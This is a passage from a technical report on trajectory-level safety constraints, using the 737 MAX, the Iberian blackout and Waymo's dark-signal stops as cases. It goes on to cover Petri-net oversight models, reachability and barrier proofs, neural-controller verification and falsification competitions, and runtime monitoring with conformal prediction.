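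These are single-step constraints on an augmented state, which now includes how far the software has already moved the stabiliser. A sensor stuck at a high reading counts as one long period and can cause at most one activation. A faulty signal that swung up and down could count as many periods, so Boeing also added a filter for oscillating readings.

The crashes are weaker evidence for trajectory constraints than they first appear, because both began with a sensor fault. The new software compares only the current readings of the two sensors and blocks MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The differences were about 20 and 59 degrees, so this single-step check would probably have prevented the automatic movements on both flights.

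The sensor fault did not make a crash inevitable. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, another crew met the same 20-degree error and several MCAS activations, but switched off the electric trim and landed safely. The crews on the fatal flights also faced many warnings about stalling, airspeed and altitude, which Boeing had left out of its MCAS tests. These distractions may partly explain why the crews failed to re-trim. The FAA treated the reliance on a single sensor, the repeated activations and the lack of a limit on their combined effect as separate safety issues, and required a remedy for each.

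### Damping oscillations before the Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in the most severe European blackout in over 20 years, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. The voltage rose too high, which had never before caused a blackout in Europe. In the 2024 Balkan blackout, the voltage had instead fallen, partly because of tap changers.

Grid voltage depends largely on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment without delivering net energy. Lightly loaded high-voltage lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage. Generators can absorb it, and so can *shunt reactors*, large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage.

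Shortly before the blackout, power had been swinging between the Iberian peninsula and the rest of Europe. Such oscillations can grow until parts of the grid separate, so the Spanish and French operators followed an agreed protocol, which included cutting Spain's exports to France. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), these measures damped the oscillations. They also reduced the load on the lines, and the voltage rose but stayed within its permitted range. The operators had also disconnected shunt reactors, which lower voltage, because the voltage had at times been low during the oscillations.

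Each decision made sense when the operators took it, but together they left the grid with a higher voltage and less equipment connected to reduce it. Operators reconnected some reactors, which helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected. The rest had to be connected manually, and the operators ran out of time.

| Time | Event | Generation lost so far in these trips (MW) |
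|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW trips in Granada | 355 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW trips in Badajoz | 1,082 |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW trips across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres | 2,010 |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses synchronism with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect | |

The three trips came within 20 seconds. A generator that disconnects can no longer absorb reactive power, so the voltage rises for the remaining generators. Their protective devices then disconnect them too, and the disconnections spread from plant to plant, much as in the Balkan cascade.

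Spain permitted up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt grid, while Portugal's limit was 420. Spanish generators were allowed to disconnect at 435 or 440 kilovolts, according to Meyer-Tien's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*. A grid at the top of Spain's permitted range was therefore at most 5 kilovolts below the voltage at which generators could disconnect. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the permitted range defined a constraint set, and operators had no assurance that every state in it was safe.

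Many wind and solar plants made the voltage harder to control because they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. For example, a solar farm generating 500 MW might absorb 100 Mvar of reactive power. If it halved its output, it would absorb only 50 Mvar, even if the voltage was already too high. ENTSO-E found that some plants changed their output so quickly that the effect on voltage resembled that of switching equipment on or off.

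The last line of defence was also poorly suited to the problem. As the frequency fell, automatic systems disconnected customers to balance supply and demand. That can stop a frequency collapse, but it also reduces the power flowing through the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

### Which requirement would have revealed the danger

A more useful requirement would have covered the next few minutes as well as the present voltage. For example, operators could require that after any one generator trips, the voltage stays below the level at which others disconnect, counting only equipment that can respond in time. Reactors that someone has to connect by hand would not count toward the margin for a 20-second cascade. Engineers would also have to test the damping protocol together with the voltage controls, starting from the grid state that the protocol produces.

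Operators could not have checked this requirement reliably that morning. According to pv magazine, they had no real-time measure of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and the amount generators supplied.

It is uncertain how much the damping itself contributed. ENTSO-E identifies no single root cause and treats weak voltage control and poorly chosen protection settings as central. Spain's rules did not specify how quickly conventional power stations had to respond to voltage changes, and some stations did not meet the requirements that did exist. The schedule for that day also included fewer voltage-controlling units than the schedule for any other day in 2025, according to EPRI, a US electricity research institute.

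The parties disagree about responsibility for the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, maintains that its reactors worked correctly and that fixed equipment cannot replace the dynamic control that certain generators were required to provide. In a statement published by Strategic Energy (2025), industry associations replied that the law did not then allow renewable plants to help control voltage. Both points could be true. If the plants had adjusted to the voltage, the same damping measures might have done no harm.

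The changes so far are less definite than those to the 737 MAX. The final report makes 23 recommendations, 13 of them directly linked to the root causes, and Spain's government has taken several measures, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). The recommendations include dynamic voltage control by generators, better protection settings, and defence plans that can handle rapid voltage changes. ENTSO-E considers the necessary technology ready for use.

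### Robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025 a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. Waymo, which runs robotaxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer.

For one car this is a cautious rule, and the wait is usually short. Waymo introduced the rule early in its deployment, and it had worked during smaller power failures, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But all the cars shared one pool of assistants, so each car's wait depended on how many others were requesting help.

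Suppose the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrive. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes, even though every car has followed its rule and no assistant has slowed down. The queue stops growing only when so many cars are stationary that few are left to make new requests.

The real figures come from Waymo's (2026) answers to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The company detected some dark traffic signals as early as noon but saw no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual number, and responses slowed. Some cars stood still at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and sped up its efforts to park the cars or call them back.

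Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, almost two per car. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car after the rest, at most 63 stops. Some of those cars were parked out of the way of traffic.

Waymo cautions that dark signals did not cause all these stops. Some cars were stuck in congestion or behind another stationary vehicle, and others were reacting to erratic drivers. The regulator's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says that determining whether the help was necessary sometimes requires reviewing the case by hand. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many junctions the confirmation rule blocked. Waymo's cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

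The contrast between the afternoon and the evening is better evidence of accumulation, because the cars followed the same rule and ran into trouble only when requests surged. The comparison is still imperfect, because traffic had changed and the sun set at about 5 pm, which may have made the junctions harder to judge. It is also unclear whether congestion from waiting cars led other cars to request help, which would have created a feedback loop.

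There is little information about the effect on emergency services. Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders took a car out of autonomous mode and moved it, and declines to speculate about responders' wider experience. That count would not capture delays to ambulances stuck behind stationary cars. Waymo also told the regulator that the event raised no safety or reliability issue to address in that proceeding. Waymo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the city's dispatch records would be better evidence.

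Waymo could have required that every request from the fleet get an answer within two minutes, and that no more than, say, 20 cars wait for an answer at the same time. A tester could check the first requirement by following each car separately, but would have to simulate many cars and a limited number of assistants to see why it fails. The second depends on the number of cars waiting across the fleet, so it can't be checked one car at a time. A car that stops when in doubt satisfies its own safety constraint but may block a junction that a fire engine needs.

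Waymo has since made two changes. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, a simple form of runtime monitor, so that staff can act sooner. Staff can also mark a whole region as having a power failure, which gives cars there more information about why the signals are dark, so they need to request confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but a person will check fewer junctions. To judge the change, Waymo would have to compare both the errors at dark junctions and the number of cars that stop, with and without confirmation.

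### Whether any of these was policy lock-in

The Iberian blackout was a regime shift, since power did not return once the high voltage had gone. Operators needed about 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and almost 16 in Spain. Voltage control in Spain had been weak because of regulations, incentives and poor compliance. The blackout exposed that weakness instead of hiding it, so it was not a clear case of policy lock-in.

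Waymo designed its confirmation rule for a small fleet and kept using it as the fleet grew. The rule had worked in earlier, smaller failures, which may have made it look adequate, much as a short trial misled the toy signal controller in the opposite direction. Those failures provided little evidence about a surge on this scale, but the rule had not removed any evidence, and Waymo began to change it within days.

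After the first 737 MAX crash, airlines kept flying the aircraft with the original MCAS for more than four months, under a directive that told crews how to respond. The FAA had looked at the previous Lion Air flight, which landed safely, and concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could diagnose and correct the fault. It thus took one crew's success in compensating for MCAS as evidence that other crews could do the same. After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft until Boeing had changed the software.

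## Checking trajectory properties before deployment

Before deployment, engineers can use a model to search for bad runs or to prove that there are none. For a small Petri net, they can do both by hand.

### An oversight net with a bad run of nine events

In this toy net, a department that supervises an automated controller starts with three oversight tokens, one per staff member, and no reliance tokens. Every interval without an incident adds one reliance token. A staff cut uses up two reliance tokens and one oversight token. Any marking with no oversight tokens is forbidden.

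| Events so far | Latest events | Reliance | Oversight | Monitor place, if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Two good intervals | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | First cut | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | Two good intervals | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Second cut | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | Two good intervals | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | Third cut | 0 | 0 | Blocks this cut |

No shorter run reaches a forbidden marking, because three cuts need six reliance tokens and each token requires a good interval. A tester who stopped every simulation after eight events would never see the failure.

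The repair is a *monitor place* that starts with two tokens and gives up one for each cut. It works like the permit in the control room with three managers. There, an engineer could list all eight markings, but here reliance tokens can pile up without limit, so the list would never end. The proof uses a token balance instead. A cut lowers oversight and the monitor by one each, and a good interval changes neither, so at all times

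oversight − monitor = 3 − 2 = 1.

The monitor can't hold fewer than zero tokens, so oversight never falls below one token, however long the run. If the department can also rehire, the event that adds an oversight token should also return a monitor token to preserve the balance.

### Events that nobody can block

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control theory*, which separates events that a supervisor can block from *uncontrollable* events that it can't. For example, a budget office can block a staff cut but can't block a resignation.

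Suppose each cut also adds a strain token, and a resignation uses up one strain token and one oversight token. The monitor above no longer works, because a cut, a resignation and another cut leave no oversight tokens, even though the office permitted only two cuts.

The office should instead limit oversight minus strain, which is the number of staff who would remain if every pending resignation happened. A resignation lowers both numbers by one and so leaves the difference unchanged. A cut lowers the difference by two. If the monitor starts with two tokens and each cut takes both, then

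oversight − strain − monitor = 1,

and oversight again stays at one or more. The office can now permit only one cut. The insulin pump's limit on the settling level works in the same way.

If staff can resign even when they are not under strain, three people may leave in a row, and no limit on cuts can prevent that. The department would have to change something else, for example switching the controller off when only one person is left.

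### What a general answer costs

The token balance took one line of arithmetic, but some unreachable markings can't be ruled out that way. Ernst Mayr proved in 1981 that a computer can always decide whether an ordinary Petri net can reach a given marking. By 2021, computer scientists had shown that the problem is *Ackermann-complete*, which means that the worst-case running time grows like the Ackermann function. That function grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, and its value at (4, 2) already has 19,729 digits.

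*Coverability* is the easier question of whether the net can reach a marking with *at least* a given number of tokens in certain places. Extra tokens never prevent an event in an ordinary net, so an engineer can work backwards and track only the smallest markings that can lead to one of these.

To use this method on the oversight net, the engineer adds a place that counts cuts and looks for markings where the count is at least three. One event earlier, the net must have a count of two, one oversight token and two reliance tokens. Two cuts before that, it must have three oversight tokens and six reliance tokens. Six good intervals produce the six reliance tokens, so the net can reach three cuts from its starting marking in nine events.

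Coverability is *EXPSPACE-complete*, so in the worst case any general method needs memory that grows exponentially with the size of the net. This is still far slower than Ackermann growth, and many practical nets are much easier than the worst case.

Basir's forbidden marking for city traffic sets minimums for the queue, for reliance and, optionally, for the amount of traffic data shaped by earlier control. It also sets a maximum for emergency capacity. The minimums fit coverability, but the maximum does not, because an extra token of capacity can take the city out of the forbidden set. In a coverability question, adding tokens never does that.

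An engineer can fix this if the city's capacity has an upper limit, say three units. The engineer adds a *complementary place* for missing capacity, which gains a token when capacity loses one and loses a token when capacity gains one. The tokens in the two places always add up to three, so "capacity at most one" becomes "missing capacity at least two". The limit must hold in the city itself, because if the city could open a fourth unit, the complementary place would block that event only in the model.

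Basir also suggests *inhibitor arcs* as safeguards. An inhibitor arc lets an event happen only if a given place is empty, which can enforce a rule that nobody may cut staff while an incident review is open. With such arcs on two places that can hold any number of tokens, a Petri net can simulate any computer program. Reachability then becomes *undecidable*, so no method can give the right answer for every net. If the department holds at most one review at a time, the rule can avoid this problem by instead requiring a token in a complementary place, which contains one only when no review is open.

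### Why computed reachable sets grow

Positions, speeds and voltages vary continuously, so verification software cannot list every state a system might reach. Instead, it computes an *over-approximation*, a simple shape guaranteed to contain all the reachable states. If this shape contains no unsafe states, the system cannot reach one. If it does contain unsafe states, the system may be able to reach them, or they may lie only in the part of the shape that the system cannot reach.

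The extra space can grow at every step, which engineers call the *wrapping effect*. Suppose each step turns every point by 45 degrees around the origin, and the starting states fill an upright square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. The true set turns without growing, and after eight steps every point is back where it started. If the software encloses each result in a new upright square, that square extends to 1.41 after one step, 2 after two and 16 after eight. After two steps the software can't prove that x stays below 2, although no point ever gets further than 1.41 from the origin.

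One remedy is to compute several steps together. In this example, two steps together turn the square by 90 degrees, which maps it exactly onto itself, so the error disappears. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach for systems controlled by a neural network. Computing steps together makes the optimisation problem larger, because it has to represent the network and the physics once for every step. Other remedies are to use more flexible shapes, or to split the set of starting states into small pieces and follow each piece separately.

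### Barrier certificates

A *barrier certificate* avoids computing the reachable set. It is a function B of the state with three properties:

- B is at most zero at every starting state.
- B is above zero at every unsafe state.
- No step leads from a state where B is at most zero to one where it is above zero.

A run that starts safely can then never become unsafe. For the turning square, B = x² + y² − 3 works because x² + y² is at most 2 at the start, is at least 4 wherever x ≥ 2, and doesn't change as the square turns. This proves safety for unlimited time, while the upright squares failed after two steps. The token balance in the oversight net is used to prove safety in the same way, for a system that moves in whole tokens.

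A control barrier function leaves the controller some choice of action, whereas a barrier certificate applies to a closed loop with a fixed controller. Akinwande and colleagues note that certificates are often hard to compute in practice, and failing to find one doesn't mean the system is unsafe.

### Results for neural controllers in 2025 and 2026

Most methods work forwards from the starting states. FABRIC also works backwards from the unsafe states. It splits a run into an early part and a short final part. It then computes the states the system can be in at the end of the early part and the states from which it may become unsafe during the final part. The system is safe if these two sets don't overlap and the early part avoids the unsafe states.

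To prove that the system reaches a goal, FABRIC needs the states from which the system *must* get there, whatever the disturbances. Any error in the backward set here has to make it too small, because the system might miss the goal from a state included by mistake.

Working backwards through a neural network is difficult because the previous state could at first be anywhere in the operating range. Akinwande and colleagues compute a rough box of possible earlier states, use that box as the new range, and repeat. For a model of an aircraft's attitude, this made the box about 200 times smaller. The table gives the times for the largest network they tested on each system.

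| System | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Simulated time | Forward analysis, both properties | FABRIC, avoid unsafe states | FABRIC, reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 600 | 2 s | 3 s | 9 s | 17 s |
| Simple car | 4 | 1,000 | 10 s | 2,928 s | 409 s | 385 s |
| Aircraft attitude | 6 | 384 | 1 s | 7,223 s | 4,182 s | 10,659 s |

One forward analysis checks both properties, so its time should be compared with the sum of the two FABRIC times. On that basis, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast for the car, but takes about twice as long for the aircraft and nearly eight times as long for the cart. Forward analysis still needed two hours to verify one second of the aircraft's motion.

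These comparisons are with a single forward method. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition in which three tools took 7 to 11 seconds to verify ten seconds of driving by a similar car. The controllers and goals were different, so the times don't show which method is better, and FABRIC's advantage over the fastest tools remains unproven.

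The 2026 competition had 12 tasks and four tools. The next table leaves out the tool immrax, which assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of at intervals.

| Task | State variables | Simulated time | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | No proof | 67 s | 825 s |
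| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | No proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | No proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No proof | No result | No proof |

For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting states into 1,024 pieces. The docking controller appears safe in simulations, but CORA's computed set "explodes over time", much as the upright squares did. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety limit itself, a maximum speed that depends nonlinearly on the distance to the other spacecraft.

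The organisers used the same tasks and hardware in 2025, and the returning tools proved, disproved and failed to settle essentially the same cases in both years. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

The navigation results suggest that better training may help more than better verification. The robust controller was trained on sets of nearby states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast as the standard controller.

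All these networks have at most a thousand neurons. Other tools can verify larger networks in isolation, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares such tools. But their proofs cover one pass from input to output. Like a single-step constraint, a proof of this kind doesn't show what happens when each output changes the next input.

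Language models are far too large for the closed-loop tools to check. In the designs that Du and Chan survey, however, the language model only chooses settings for a faster controller. An engineer could therefore ignore how the model chooses and treat each new setting as an uncontrollable event. The proof would have to cover every permitted setting in every order. Du and Chan also assume that new settings arrive no faster than the language model can compute them. This delay acts as a minimum dwell time, which may be long enough to rule out the harmful kind of fast switching.

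### Searching for a violating run

If engineers can't prove that a system is safe, they can search for violations in simulation, which is called *falsification*. The software simulates a run, computes its robustness score, and changes the inputs to try to get the score below zero. Anyone can confirm a violation by rerunning the simulation with the same inputs.

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools. Each tool had ten trials per requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per trial. In one task, a simulated car must stay below a speed of 120 (in the model's units) for 20 seconds, whatever the driver does with the throttle and brake.

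Random inputs never broke this requirement. The tool ForeSee broke it in eight of the ten trials, after 473 simulations on average. CRLFal, which learns from feedback during each run as well as at the end, broke it in all ten, after 31 simulations on average. GLLMPro, which uses the language model GPT-5 to suggest inputs, broke it on the first simulation in every trial.

The violation probably requires keeping the throttle high and the brake off for most of the run. A random sequence rarely does this, but the strategy is obvious to anyone who knows how cars work. The benchmark may also have been in GPT-5's training data, since researchers have used it for about a decade.

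The robustness score can mislead a search when a requirement mixes different units. In another task, if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, the car must stay below a speed of 35 for the first four seconds. The software scores this "if" by taking the larger of two numbers, how far the engine is above its limit and how far the car is below the speed limit. At 3,500 revolutions per minute and a speed of 45, the numbers are 500 and −10, so the score is 500. Driving faster doesn't change the score, so it doesn't guide the search on speed until the engine is almost within its limit. ForeSee avoids this problem by working on one part of the formula at a time.

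Failing to find a violation does little to prove that a requirement holds. None of the tools tested on a steam condenser's pressure requirement found a violation, so either the requirement holds or violations are hard to find.

### What 3,000 clean runs prove

Statistical testing gives a failed search some meaning, provided that the tester draws the runs independently from a fixed distribution. If each run has a probability p of violating the requirement, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For 3,000 clean runs,

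(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%.

The bound is about 3/n after n clean runs, so a tester needs about three million clean runs to get it down to one in a million.

The bound applies only to the distribution the tester simulated. Suppose a car violates its requirement only on wet roads, and 1% of the simulated runs have wet roads. An overall violation rate of 0.1% would then mean a violation in one in ten wet runs. In a city where 20% of journeys are on wet roads, the overall rate could be 2%.

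The speed requirement is an example. If the random tests used their full budget, they ran 15,000 simulations without a violation, which puts an upper bound of about 0.02% on the probability that a random test violates the requirement. Yet a driver who holds the throttle down may violate it on the first attempt. The bound doesn't apply to drivers or to controllers that pursue a goal, because they don't choose their actions at random.

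More elaborate statistics can also make a system look safer than it is. Part-X, a method in the competition, fits a statistical model to the scores and estimates the share of possible inputs that lead to a violation. For a requirement on the gaps in a line of five cars, it found no violation and gave a 95% upper bound of zero on that share, but ForeSee and CRLFal each found violations in eight of their ten trials. For another requirement on the same cars, Part-X found violations in nine of ten trials and still reported an upper bound of zero. The violating inputs probably fill such a small part of the range that the estimate missed them. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse these bounds in depth.

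### What each method proves

| Method | What a successful result proves about the model | Length of run covered | What remains open if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token balance | No run reaches the forbidden marking | Unlimited | Whether the marking is reachable |
| Full Petri-net analysis | Whether the marking is reachable | Unlimited | Everything, if the computer runs out of time or memory |
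| Over-approximated reachable set | No run from the chosen starting states becomes unsafe | Usually a fixed time | Whether the overlap is real or an error of approximation |
| Barrier certificate | No run from the chosen starting states becomes unsafe | Unlimited | Whether another certificate exists |
| Falsification | At least one run violates the requirement | The simulated time | Whether any violation exists |
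| Statistical testing | Violations are probably rarer than a stated rate | The simulated time | How rare violations are, if the bound is too weak to be useful |

Small modelling choices can reverse a result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a neural network that updates its command every 0.05 seconds swings a pendulum into the required range in time. The same network fails under immrax's assumption that it reacts continuously. The choice of which runs to check matters just as much. A correct proof based on Boeing's assumption about re-trimming would have missed the runs that led to the 737 MAX crashes.

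### Whether anyone can validate a model of an institution

Engineers can check a pendulum model against thousands of swings, but a city may cut its traffic staff only a few times in a decade, which leaves few cases for checking a model of those cuts. If ten cities each ran an adaptive controller for a year without losing effective oversight, the 95% upper bound on the yearly risk of losing it would still be 26%, even if the cities were independent and alike.

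Basir's proofs concern markings, and a function φ translates each marking into a condition of the real institution. He gives no procedure for testing φ. In his example of a public agency that scores people for risk, a reliance token can stand for a new routing rule, a dashboard that rewards staff for agreeing with the score, or a purchase that makes the score the default. Two auditors could easily count these differently. The agency could at least have them count independently from the same records. If one found three tokens and the other six, a threshold of five would be unusable because they would disagree about whether it had been reached.

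An agency can also replay its records through the net. If the net can't produce a sequence of events that happened, the model is wrong. A successful replay is weaker evidence that the model is right, because the dangerous event may not have happened yet. Basir holds that the variables and their connections change as the system operates, so a model that fitted last year's records may not fit next year's.

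The oversight net offers a possible way around part of this difficulty. Its token balance depends on whether the budget office actually refuses a third cut and whether staff can be lost in any other way. An auditor can test the first condition by submitting a third cut. Nobody knows how to measure how quickly reliance grows or how much of it managers need before they cut staff, but the balance doesn't depend on either. The methods can already be used for rules like these, but the evidence doesn't yet support using them to predict how an institution's habits will change.

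Even the narrow proof assumes that an oversight token stands for someone who can take control. The department would need unannounced drills to check this. If the last remaining operator can't clear a route for an ambulance, the department has lost oversight, although the net still shows one token.

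## Checking trajectory properties during operation

A proof made before deployment applies to a model, and the real system may behave differently, so engineers can also check each run as it happens. They do this with a *runtime monitor*, a program that reads the run so far and reports whether a requirement is violated, satisfied or undecided. Waymo's alert for sudden rises in requests is a simple example. Unlike the monitor place in a Petri net, a runtime monitor only reports, so a person or another part of the system has to act on the result.

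### Three verdicts on an unfinished run

The monitor reports a violation once the run has a bad prefix, meaning that every continuation violates the requirement. It reports satisfaction once every continuation meets the requirement, and otherwise the verdict is undecided. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) calls a prefix definitive if it is enough to determine whether the run meets the requirement, without further observation.

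The table applies this to the rule that every emergency vehicle gets a green light within 60 seconds of requesting one. The times are made up for illustration.

| Time (s) | What happens | Verdict on the latest request | Verdict on the whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | First ambulance requests a green light | Undecided | Undecided |
| 65 | The light turns green | Satisfied | Undecided |
| 100 | Second ambulance requests a green light | Undecided | Undecided |
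| 148 | Still red | Undecided | Undecided |
| 160 | Still red | Undecided | Undecided |
| 161 | Still red | Violated | Violated |

The monitor can't declare the whole run satisfied while the junction is operating, because a later request might go unanswered. The violation also occurs without any new event, so the monitor needs a clock as well as a list of events, as *Efficient Monitoring of Timed Properties* (2022) points out. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) adds a *time horizon*, the earliest time at which the monitor could reach a definite verdict. For the second ambulance, that is just after 160 seconds.

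The monitor in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) works in the same way. If a pilot has 30 seconds to read back an instruction, the monitor reports a missing readback only after the 30 seconds have passed.

Such a report helps an investigator, but it comes too late to help the ambulance. If clearing the junction takes up to 12 seconds, as in the earlier example, the light had to start changing by 148 seconds, and the monitor had not reached a verdict by then.

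### Forecasting the rest of the run

*Predictive monitoring* forecasts the rest of the run and raises an alarm if the forecast comes too close to a violation. In *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use a trained model to predict the remaining states, compute the robustness score of the predicted run, and subtract an allowance for forecast error.

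The allowance comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. In a simplified example for the junction, engineers have records of 19 earlier requests. For each request, they compute the forecast the monitor would have made 20 seconds later. The error is the predicted margin minus the actual margin, so a positive error means the forecast was too optimistic. They sort the 19 errors and use the 18th smallest, say 9 seconds, as the allowance.

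If a new forecast puts the green light 47 seconds after the request, the predicted margin is 13 seconds, and subtracting the 9-second allowance leaves 4 seconds. If the forecast is 54 seconds, the same calculation gives −3 seconds and the monitor raises an alarm. The junction then still has 28 seconds to start changing the light.

The method guarantees that the actual margin is at least as large as the reduced one with a probability of at least 90%. This requires *exchangeability*, which means that the 19 old runs and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new run's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 20 errors, so it has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the allowance. The guarantee holds even with a poor forecasting model, but such a model leads to a larger allowance and more alarms. A 90% guarantee needs at least 9 old runs, and a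 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999.

The 90% is an average over all runs, so the monitor can still meet its target if 5% of ambulances come from a side street and the forecast is much too optimistic for every one of them. *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios* (Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by generating many possible futures, sorting them by type of behaviour (such as turning left or going straight) and calibrating each type separately.

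The guarantee also covers only a forecast at one fixed time, so a monitor that makes a new forecast every second has many chances to be wrong. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) instead uses successful robot runs to calibrate an alarm threshold for the whole run. This limits the share of successful runs with a false alarm, but not the share of failures that the monitor misses.

### When conditions change after calibration

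Exchangeability fails if the new run takes place under different conditions. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility, social norms and how agents affect one another.

Zhao and colleagues allow for a limited change in conditions. One measure of this change is ε, the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. If the permitted failure rate is δ, engineers set the allowance at roughly the 1 − δ + ε quantile of the errors, instead of the 1 − δ quantile.

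The first test used the altitude of a simulated F-16, with stronger artificial noise than in the calibration data. The target was 80% coverage, meaning the actual margin should be at least as large as the reduced one in 80% of runs. With ε set to 0.142, the allowance was about the 94th percentile of the errors. Over 50 repetitions of 100 test runs each, only the version with this larger allowance reached the target.

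In a second simulation, a drone swarm flew at a reference speed of 5.9 instead of 6. The adjusted method's coverage was again centred above 80%, but this small change in speed gave an estimated ε of 0.172, close to the 0.2 at which no finite allowance would have been enough.

A controller can also cause the change. Suppose a self-driving car keeps a certain distance from a pedestrian's predicted path. If engineers increase the distance, the car drives differently and the pedestrian may react differently. The engineers can then no longer use the old forecast errors to determine how large the distance should be.

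Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, therefore calculate the distance for the next policy as

latest measured error bound + β × change in policy,

where β limits how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to a change in the car's actions. In their simulation, they aimed for 90% of pedestrian paths to stay inside the predicted region.

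| Method | Share of paths inside the predicted region |
|---|---|
| Recalibrate and add the term for the policy change | Stayed at the 90% target |
| Recalibrate without that term | Near zero in early rounds, then recovered |
| Calibrate only once | Fell to near zero |

These figures measure failed predictions, not collisions. In a second simulation, one drone flew among five others, and no method led to a collision. The other drones had learned in training to avoid collisions, so they reacted little to the changes in policy. The robust method cut the required distance from 8 metres to about 1 metre within five rounds while coverage stayed above 90%.

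The guarantee depends on β, which engineers have to know or estimate. The proof that the distance eventually settles also requires a feedback gain below 1/3 (the gain measures how strongly a change in the distance alters the distance needed next). The drone simulation used a gain of 0.6, so the proof doesn't explain why the distance settled in that simulation.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the calibration until the other agents' behaviour stops changing. They prove that the behaviour settles if the combined sensitivity of the calibration and the controller is below 1, a condition much like the one for repeated retraining to converge. In simulations with two and three agents, success rates improved by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The guarantee applies to the settled behaviour, so earlier rounds may not meet it.

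### From an alarm to an action

Even an accurate alarm may leave little time to respond. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor for a robot working at a stove caught 8 of 11 failures and raised one false alarm in 8 successful attempts. The alarm came a median of two seconds before the human operator stopped the robot. That might be enough time for an automatic response, but hardly enough for a person who is watching something else.

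Some reported early warnings also reflect the length of the run. If failed attempts last longer than successful ones, a monitor can score well just by measuring time. *EgoOddball* (2026) cites results from *RESCUE* (2026) in which a simple counter separated failures from successes perfectly. Controlling for early exposure reduced another monitor's score from 0.979 to 0.637, where 0.5 is chance. *RESCUE* recommends judging monitors together with the interventions they trigger. It does this by restoring a robot to saved states and comparing the effort needed to finish the task.

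Hobbs and colleagues describe an incident that shows why the intervention matters. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice warned of the altitude and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student couldn't respond. The aircraft's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

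### The gatekeeper method

The gatekeeper method of Agrawal and Panagou lets a system follow its plan only while it has a safe backup path. It builds a candidate path that follows the plan up to a chosen switching time and then the backup path. The backup path must end in a *backup set*, an invariant set of safe states with a known backup controller. If the whole candidate is safe, the system commits to it. Otherwise it keeps to the last candidate it accepted.

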